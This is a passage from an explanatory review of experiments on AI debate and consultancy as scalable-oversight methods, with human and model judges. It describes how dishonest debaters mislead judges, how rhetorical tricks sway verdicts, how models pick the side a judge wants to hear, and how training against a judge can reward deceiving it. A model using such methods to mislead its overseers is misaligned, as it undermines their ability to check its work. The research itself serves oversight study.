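Model debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used the same kind of hidden story. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write sixteen versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated as most persuasive. The 21 human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy. Judges were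 more accurate when they were confident. When the researchers dropped every verdict below 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%.

In further runs with model judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. Extra persuasive skill helped the debater arguing for the right answer more than it helped the opponent, which was the hope behind the 2018 proposal.

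Other researchers gave human reviewers a critique instead of a debate. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with the critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone. Unlike those reviewers, the payroll manager cannot read code, and someone who cannot tell a real bug from an imaginary one may reject a good program because of the critique.

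### What hiding the text does

Suppose a judge has to decide why a ship's captain turned back, and one sentence late in the story gives the reason. In a debate, the honest side quotes that sentence to the judge. In a consultancy where the consultant has to defend the wrong answer, the judge sees it only if they happen to ask the right question. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

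Khan and colleagues report that human judges were 88% accurate with debate, ten points higher than with consultancy. This gap partly reflects whether the decisive passage reached the judge. Annotators who could read the stories in full had scored 89% on questions from the same difficult set, which suggests that the debaters passed on nearly everything a judge needed. Debaters have much less to pass on when the judge has the text from the start. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate gave model judges who had the text no consistent advantage over answering directly.

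Both experiments also relied on software that marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would be unable to tell. The payroll manager has no such tool for claims about code. A critic could provide a similar check by naming an employee whose pay comes out wrong, since the manager can compare that pay with the employee's contract.

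Mistakes in debates look easier to fix than mistakes in consultancies. In the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater often failed to use important evidence (46%) or the judge missed a clear argument (38%). In a quarter of these debates, the judge stopped after a single round. Better debaters and a minimum number of rounds might prevent some of these errors, although more skill would also help the dishonest side.

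### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the story experiments had no stake in the answer. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began with between 45% and 55% confidence in each side. But people who oversee an AI system will often have a view before they hear any argument, and may then give too much weight to arguments that support it, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

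Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 as their subject because many people had already made up their minds about it. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 judges with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 who were sceptics. Judges gave a verdict on a claim, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then gave a second verdict. They could ask questions, and the models cited sources. The researchers collected 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant. They also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

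Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Debate helped mainstream judges and sceptics about equally, raising both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. Final accuracy was therefore 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy for mainstream judges and 4.7 points higher for sceptics, though the 4.7-point gap could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

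Judges tended to follow the consultant, even though the consultant was wrong about half the time. Based on the study's figures, the final verdict matched the consultant's position in about 73% of sessions. Judges whose first answer the consultant contradicted switched sides in about 60% of cases, although Rahman and colleagues suggest that disagreement often triggered resistance. Judges did show some discernment, because when contradicted they gave up a wrong first answer 75% of the time and a right one 51% of the time.

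Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Debate was less effective at correcting confident mistakes. Of the judges who began at least 70% sure of a wrong answer, a third corrected it after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, though this difference could be due to chance.

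Judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a judge states and the truth, so lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than 0.25, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is much worse.

### Ten unfamiliar technologies

The 507 participants in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues published in October 2026, judged claims about scientific and technological developments instead of a hidden story. The ten developments were ones that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules. The researchers wrote ten pairs of specific statements on each topic, with one true and one false statement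 in each pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then decided the technology was not viable.

Participants first stated a general belief, in this case about whether reliable supersonic aircraft exist, and then chose between the two specific statements. They then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned answer, and chose again. Some took part in a group discussion afterwards. The p-values below are corrected for the number of tests.

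| Procedure | Sample | Right before | Right after | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Majority vote of three judges | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
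| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The main result, a gain of 16 percentage points, comes from a net change of 15 people. Before the debate, 38 of the 92 judges were right. Nineteen then corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one, so 53 were right afterward.

Accuracy started low because Carro and colleagues balanced the group so that about half the judges began with the false general belief, which made the false specific statement more attractive. These judges improved from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing. Judges with the true general belief improved from 62% to 70%. Better-informed people would have fewer mistakes to correct, so the same debates would probably help them less. The final accuracy across all judges was 57.6%, but with only 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so the true accuracy could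 be 50%, the same as guessing.

The final scores alone do not show a clear difference between debate and consultancy either. Judges ended up right 53 times out of 92 after a debate and 39 times out of 80 after a consultancy. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. How judges changed their minds is better evidence. After a debate, 35% of those who had started wrong switched sides, compared with 11% of those who had started right. After a consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%. So judges were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one after a debate, but about equally likely to change either after a consultancy. Consultancy also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

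The researchers report that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, but their evidence is weak. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic. Accuracy was higher afterwards, but the gain was not statistically significant (corrected p = 1.0). The case for transfer rests on the similar final scores in the two debate conditions, 57.6% and 58.4%. However, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

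The 65.3% comes from simulated votes, for which the researchers afterwards formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and weighted each person's answer by their stated confidence. This produced two more correct groups out of 72 than a simple majority vote. In the discussion experiment, individual judges had already reached 63.0% accuracy after reading the debate, so voting may add only a little. Talking to one another did not improve their accuracy, which was 62.2% afterwards, although their confidence had risen.

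Carro and colleagues probably made lying harder by telling each debater to argue in line with the matching general belief, an instruction meant to stop the two from drifting towards the same position. The debater on the false side of the supersonic question therefore had to deny that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and its opponent could point to Concorde. A debater free to choose a subtler lie might have done better.

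### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from model judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change that could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models probably knew many of the answers from their training data, so the debates gave them little new information.

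To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed some model judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whichever belief it started with. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 50% to 60% overall after debate, so the title's claim that weaker models "do not" correct their judgements is too sweeping.

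It is also unclear how closely a model with an assigned belief resembles a person who holds it. Carro and colleagues instructed the judges to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. They accept that these instructions may have conflicted for the models, so some results may reflect how each model follows instructions.

Panels of seven model judges were no more accurate than panels of three, and when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of identical models, a judge that was alone or outnumbered gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. In panels of seven that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Those judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the experiment cannot show which kind of variety mattered.

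### Judges who know the model is usually right

AI models are usually more reliable advisers than these assigned consultants, so their users have more reason to believe them. Recchia and colleagues told participants that their model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and its own answer was right on three-quarters of the questions.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Everyone could chat with the model, and half could first read its arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. Overall accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%. People who had both arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the questions the model got wrong, where an overseer is most useful,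 the people with both arguments did better. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

The second study allowed much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same model. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Ten people who did the research with no AI help also scored 73%.

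The freelancers ended their research more confident in the model's answer than when they began, even when that answer was wrong. This was true even of those who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this increase in confidence to confirmation bias. Someone who expects the model to be right may find a source that supports one of its claims and become surer of its conclusion, even though that claim does not settle the question. Similarly, the manager could spend an afternoon checking a faulty payroll program and end up trusting it more.

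Neither study tested debate in full. The first had no rebuttals, and in the second nobody argued against the model. The research questions were also poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would guide a non-expert's research productively. These studies are better evidence about how strongly a model's answer sways people than about the value of a capable opponent.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with an unreliable model outscored both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions, conversations that led to right answers were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person compared with 5.6 for wrong answers. A replication showed a larger gap, 3.6 compared with 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered what they knew and accepted the model's answers on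 the rest. That strategy beats the model only while people can answer questions that it gets wrong, so it will fail as models improve. But people may also have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. On the reading questions, conversation length made no difference.

### Debate against open consultancy

Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which an oversight procedure with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. There still appears to be none as of December 2026. Michael, Khan, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues all told the consultant which answer to defend, so none of their experiments tested open consultancy. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant defend its own solution, but they used models as judges.

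Some of the human studies do allow a rougher comparison, with a person who simply accepts a model's answer.

| Study | Help the judges received | Judges' accuracy | A model answering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Debate about a hidden story | 88% | 92.5%, with the story |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate about an unfamiliar technology | 57.6% | 85%, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Arguments for both answers and a chat | 73% | 75% |
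| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Research questions and web search | 73% | 75% |

The judges did not beat the model in any of these studies. The gap was largest in the technology experiment, where a participant could have done far better by asking Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters. The comparison is approximate because people and models did not always get the same set of questions.

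Whether debate is worth using also depends on the models' honesty. When Khan and colleagues' judges scored 88%, one of the two debaters was lying in every session, and the judge did not know which. A person who deferred to a single model would have scored 92.5% if the model was honest, and close to zero if it was trying to mislead. Debate might therefore be worth using despite a loss of a few points of accuracy, because it could protect against a misleading model. The main evidence on how well it does this with human judges is the unplanned comparison in Recchia and colleagues' first study, on the questions that the model got wrong.

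### Persuasion that goes unanswered

A liar in a debate can also try to win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most versions, one side used a technique designed to exploit a known bias. That side gave undue weight to the first information presented, reasoned fallaciously, used needless jargon or spoke at greater length. The researchers assigned these techniques equally often to the side with the right suspect and to the other side.

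The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four seemed to help, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any one.

This is good evidence that rhetoric can sway people who are reading a debate, but the word "compromised" in the title overstates the result. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if the technique had swayed at least one of six model judges and had not put any of them off, so they selected for techniques that worked. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the fallacy or asked what the jargon meant, although debate relies on such replies. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, which a sensible judge might take into account. An opponent who could respond might reduce the effect, but the experiment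 does not show by how much.

Michael and colleagues' debaters could respond to each other, and rhetoric or style played a part in only 8% of the wrong verdicts. But those debaters were people who had taken part in a limited number of debates. Training that rewards a model for winning would favour any technique that works on judges, including some that nobody has thought to test.

### From test questions to real experts' claims

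The human experiments give some reason to add an opponent, especially if the model might be lying and the opponent can produce evidence the person can check. But the experiments were much tidier than most real decisions.

In almost every debate, one side was defending the right answer, and in the story experiments that side also had the text that proved it. But a critic of the payroll program may have overlooked the same bug as the proposer, in which case neither side is defending the right answer. Experiments with model judges suggest that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The human studies mostly ensured that debaters had this advantage by giving them the evidence.

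Researchers also needed questions with known answers so they could score the judges. This excludes claims that experts have not settled, which are among the claims people will most want AI to help with. Even for the stories, Michael and colleagues asked judges to identify the answer that the question's author had marked as correct, and 13% of the wrong verdicts in debates involved a faulty question. An expert's claim can also be partly right, or right for one purpose and wrong for another, which a choice between two fixed answers cannot capture.

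The arguments were also short. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words and describe their questions as structurally simple. Obfuscated arguments, the problem that most worries the theorists, need many steps, so these experiments offer almost no evidence about them. A critic who can refute a false claim about Concorde in one sentence might not find the hidden flaw in a long derivation.

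The developers of the model debaters had also trained them to be honest, which made them reluctant to defend the false answers the researchers assigned. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results would hold for a model that is inclined to deceive. Such a model might lie more skilfully than GPT-4 did in 2023, which would make a one-sided adviser more dangerous and an opponent more valuable, provided the opponent could rebut the lies.

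Finally, most judges were paid volunteers who spent a few minutes on a question that did not affect them. A professional overseer would have more time and more at stake, and could order tests or consult colleagues. Jurors are closer to such an overseer in some respects, and research on them is much older than the AI experiments. Among those experiments, Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had the most time and some of the best incentives, yet they still became more confident in wrong answers.

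An experiment closer to the manager's problem would start with a strong model's own answer and give only some of the judges a critic, which would be free to agree with the answer. It would use questions that experts can settle only after long work, and it would count false acceptances and false rejections separately. No published study with human judges appears to have done all of this.

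## Experiments with weaker models as judges

Recruiting people to judge hundreds of debates is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker AI model as the judge instead. They can then give the same debate to several judges, or rerun the debates with one rule changed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made about five million calls to models for their 2024 study, far more than any budget for human judges would allow.

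Using a weaker model in place of a human judge assumes that the model makes roughly the same kinds of mistakes as a person judging a subject they don't know well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* provides some evidence against this, since debate helped people but gave weaker model judges no comparable gain in most settings. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for models, because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly. The judge and the debaters also often come from the same family of models, so they may share blind spots that a person would not have.

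The assumption matters less where a model will also be the judge in practice. AI companies already use models to rate other models' answers during training, and an experiment with a model judge tests a similar setup.

### The 2024 comparison

In Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro argued and four models judged, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Three of the nine question sets depended on an article the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

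Debate produced more accurate verdicts than assigned consultancy throughout. It reliably beat the judge working alone only when an article was hidden from the judge, and even then Gemma 7B gained nothing. Every judge did best when it could read the article itself. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and both the weakest judge and the judge that matched the debaters did worse with a debate than without one.

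To find out why judges failed, Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often even though the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

Another analysis covered the cases in which the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges believed a lone consultant about as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones. The model chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the question type, so the small loss could outweigh the large gain. On questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall under open consultancy than when there was an opponent.

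### A critic that may agree

The best evidence that debate can beat open consultancy comes from Elasky and colleagues. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The proposer writes a solution to a problem.
2. The critic reads the solution and commits itself to agreeing or disagreeing.
3. The proposer and the critic each make two speeches, writing at the same time.
4. The judge, which can see the problem, the solution and the arguments, decides whether the solution is correct.

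The macro-F1 scores below come from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an online account that the team rewrote in June 2026. The problems were 976 programming tasks, which hidden tests could score, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends the same solution as in the debate, but without a critic.

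| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | 0.777 | 0.791 |
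| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairings. It made no detectable difference for the last two, though a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points could have gone undetected. A judge can be far too weak to do a task and still check someone else's work on it. For example, Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it judged most solutions correctly with a critic's help.

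About half of debate's 14-point gain over consultancy on code came from the wording of the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own checks, and Qwen3.5-35B sometimes invented bugs in correct programs as a result. With a simpler prompt, its consultancy score rose to 0.774 while its debate score barely changed, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider the smaller figure more reliable. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those larger gains may also depend on wording.

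The improvement did not come from giving the judges more to read. When the team added a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution, one Qwen judge showed no clear gain and the other got worse.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Based on the published error counts, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 49% of the wrong answers after a consultancy and 22% after a debate. For Claude Opus 4.5 the rate fell from 70% to 47%, and for Qwen3.5-35B from about 61% to 33%. All three rejected few right answers under either procedure.

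A proposer's defence makes a judge more willing to accept the proposer's answer. This helps when the answer is right. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, rejected many correct puzzle solutions when it saw no arguments, and far fewer when it saw a defence. But a defence also makes the judge more likely to accept wrong answers. A critic can counter this by giving the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes a proposed program fail.

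The critics missed real flaws more often than they reported false ones. On the puzzles, they objected to a right answer in fewer than 2% of all cases, so a judge that followed them rejected few good solutions. On code, the figure ranged from 3% to 11% and was highest for the weakest critic.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

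Both conditions held for the three pairings that improved. In the other two, the critic classified answers about as well as the judge did alone, so it could add little. A more obvious predictor, whether the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, did not distinguish the pairings that improved from those that didn't. It held in all five, but it did not guarantee that the stronger model was better at checking than the judge.

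In one programming task, a critique helped the judge find a bug it had missed without one. The program had to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a requested total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program accepted a request for 3. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs, found no problem and approved the program. After the critic explained the minimum, the judge tried three points with a total of 3 and saw the program fail.

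The gpt-oss-20B judge rejected an equally good objection. A program printed 4 for an input of zero when the right answer was 1, and the critic named that input. The judge incorrectly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

To measure this behaviour more widely, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge did any checking of its own. The judges that benefited from debate almost always did their own checking. The gpt-oss-20B judge checked in 82% of the consultancies reviewed but only 31% of the debates, as if the critic's presence had made checking seem unnecessary. These rates cover only correct verdicts, and no person verified the labels.

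Other evidence suggests that even the three judges that benefited from debate mostly deferred to the critic. Elasky and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. The overall results fit this explanation. After a debate, the three judges were right about 92%, 81% and 88% of the time, while always adopting the critic's verdict would have given 91%, 78% and 89%.

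This limits what the experiment shows about oversight. Someone who trusts the critic could skip the judge and lose almost nothing. A separate judge is worth having mainly when the critic might be dishonest, and no critic in these experiments was trying to mislead anyone.

The conditions are also hard to separate, because there were only five pairings and the conditions always held or failed together. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that fits their data.

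### Why rebuttals added nothing

The whole improvement came from the critic's opening message. In the pairings that benefited, judges who read only the solution and this message agreed with judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On code, leaving out the speeches halved the text and cut the cost by almost two-thirds for the larger Qwen models.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had also found no benefit from extra rounds. One reason may be that the critics raised few false objections, which left the proposer little to rebut. When a critic did make a mistake, a rebuttal did not always correct it. In one puzzle, the critic misread a 6 as a 7 and repeated the mistake after the proposer quoted the correct row.

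A dishonest critic would give the proposer more to answer. Rebuttals could also matter in training, where the models can learn to use them better.

### Mathematics and the choice of measure

The June 2026 update added more than 700 mathematics problems and three pairings, which brought the total to eight. Debate beat consultancy in five of them. With the gpt-oss models, which had shown no gain on code, the judge's mathematics score rose from 0.682 with consultancy to 0.746 with debate. But the judge scored 0.750 when it read the solution with no arguments at all, so the proposer's defence had misled it and the critic only offset that effect. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge scored higher with debate (0.690) than with the solution alone (0.641), so the critic did help.

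Mathematics is also an awkward test because the researchers could grade only the final answer. In their pilot debates, a critic approved a correct final answer after accepting an unproved claim that the whole solution depended on. This counts as a success under their grading, even though the critic failed to check the argument.

Bad grading had already distorted an earlier experiment by the same team. On BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, debate appeared to make judges worse. They accepted 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The team traced this to flaws in the benchmark. An automated review flagged 57% of its 1,140 tasks for problems such as ambiguous instructions or faulty tests, so some of the answers marked wrong were right.

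A commenter on the online account, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, raised two objections. The first was that macro-F1 can reward guessing. Elasky and colleagues calculated that judges who guessed at random, but accepted answers at the same rates as the actual judges on code, would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy. That difference accounts for about one point of the 14-point gap. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points on code, about 11 on the puzzles and 2.5 to 5 in the two mathematics pairings that benefited.

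The commenter also objected that a critic that may agree is just part of a better grading system, and that oversight research needs to test real adversaries. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are not adversarial in that sense. Their results are good evidence that an independent check helps when the checker is competent and sincere, but they don't show how well a judge would cope with a critic or proposer that tried to deceive it.

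### Looking for the crux

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, went further and asked the models to resolve their disagreements. Two models answer a question separately. If their answers differ, they look for the crux, the premise or step that explains the difference. Each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's during an exchange of up to five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the verdict.

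The researchers tested this on about 620 expert-level questions in science and other fields, using only questions on which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. These are the average accuracies of two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B:

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Standard debate, with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who do not interact | 57.0% |
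| Looking for the crux | 62.1% |

Standard debate did badly. Choosing at random between the two models' answers would have scored 50%, and judges did better when they read two separate explanations than when they read a debate. Looking for the crux beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the gain depended heavily on the models, averaging 21 points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking and only 4 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

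This procedure is probably no longer contestation. Neither model has an incentive to find fault, and the judge hardly decides anything. The models reached agreement in about 98% of cases, and the judge adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607. The result therefore depends almost entirely on which model changes its answer to match the other's. The procedure resembles methods in which models discuss a question and vote, with a judge added at the end.

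Always accepting the stronger model's initial answer would have worked slightly better than the discussion. The stronger model in each pair started with the right answer 64.6% of the time on average, compared with 62.1% accuracy for the discussion.

Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when both models settle on the wrong answer. The judge then sees two experts agree and has no sign of the error. The models' stated confidence gives little warning either, since the published scores imply that GLM-4.6 reported high confidence in nearly all its choices, right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are honest, and acknowledge that a dishonest model would undermine both their procedure and debate.

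For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, looking for the crux of a disagreement beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but fell about 3 points behind with stronger ones. Judges who can follow a dispute learn something from it that the final agreement leaves out.

### Arguing against one's own belief

Jiang and colleagues' debaters defended answers they had reached themselves. In most other experiments, researchers assign the sides, so a model may have to argue for something it would normally deny. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this affects how well the model argues.

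The researchers used moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. A model counted as believing an answer if it gave that answer consistently, including when they reworded the question. This left 145 of the original 300 questions. Four models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

All four models won debates more often when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant.

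The judge's own opinions may explain part of this. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the same side about 85% of the time, whichever debater argued for it. A judge that shared the debaters' views would pick their sincere arguments more often, even if those arguments were no better than the insincere ones. Carro and colleagues did not measure the judge's beliefs, and they could not measure its accuracy because the questions had no right answers.

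If the effect is real, debates with assigned sides are harder to interpret. When the model's own answer is right, the copy assigned the wrong answer will argue less persuasively than a model that believed it, so the experiment makes the truth look easier to defend than it is. The handicap falls on the copy defending the truth when the model's own answer is wrong. Assigned debates may therefore work best on questions the model could already answer, and people have the least need for debate on those questions.

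Assigned consultancy has the same problem. Kenton and colleagues found that consultants who had chosen a wrong answer fooled judges more often than those assigned one. They suggest this is because models choose wrong answers on harder questions, but the consultants' greater conviction could also have contributed.

Letting models choose their side creates a different problem, because they may choose the answer the judge wants to hear. When Carro and colleagues described to a model a judge whose views conflicted with its own, the model often chose to defend the judge's view.

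### How large a gap can the judge bridge?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly these procedures fail as the capability gap between the overseer and the AI system grows.

They defined the gap as the difference between two models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Elo ratings come from chess. If one model is rated g points above another, the chance that the weaker model wins a comparison is

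1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

With a rating gap of 400 points, the weaker model should win about one comparison in 11. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as a debate judge and as a debater, and plotted these against its general rating. They used 20 questions from each of four question sets.

Models became better judges as their general ability rose, while debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat. The flat ratings are expected, because a more capable debater is better at defending both true and false answers. Engels and colleagues find the result encouraging because it suggests that a good judge could cope with very persuasive debaters. On one of the four question sets, however, more capable models were not noticeably better judges.

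From these trends, they estimate that oversight through debate would succeed 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 points. This estimate takes into account the option of using a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a somewhat stronger one. For the other three games they studied, which included finding hidden flaws in code, the estimated success rates were between 9% and 14%. Debate's rate is much higher, but a judge who guesses gets 50% of debates right, so at this gap the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. In the other games, a random player almost never wins.

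The estimate for a 400-point gap is also an extrapolation, because the highest-rated model they tested was only 274 points above the lowest. A general rating may also be a poor guide to ability on a particular task. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the outcome depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at checking that kind of answer.

The results suggest that debate helps most when the gap in ability between critic and judge is moderate. When a model as strong as the critic replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge, the gain over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3.3, because the new judge could find most of the errors unaided. The small Qwen3-4B judge gained nothing and often repeated the critic's points without checking them. Gemma 7B was also too weak to benefit in the 2024 experiments.

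Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on the intended task before relying on debate. An organisation could do this for payroll programs by testing the critic and the judge on programs with known bugs. It could not do this for questions that no one can yet answer, because it would have no correct answers to score the critic and the judge against.

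## Experiments that train models against an opponent

Most of the debaters described so far had not been trained against their judge. During training, a model argues thousands of cases before the same judge, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour that won more likely. A model can win by giving the right answer or by exploiting a consistent error by the judge, such as trusting a confident tone, and training reinforces both just as readily. The model can therefore become good at misleading its judge without being asked to, and a weakness in the judge that hardly matters in one debate can come to decide most of them.

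The 2018 proposal relied on an opponent to prevent this, because an opponent rewarded for winning has a reason to expose the other side's tricks. But the opponent can also win by tricking the judge, and theory does not settle which effect is stronger with ordinary training methods and imperfect judges.

Training also changes what counts as success. In the largest experiment of this kind, Kenton and colleagues kept only the proposer's first answer for later use and treated the rest of the debate as a way to produce accurate rewards. The payroll manager would receive a program without a debate, and would care whether the training had made that program more likely to be correct.

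### Two sides without a dispute

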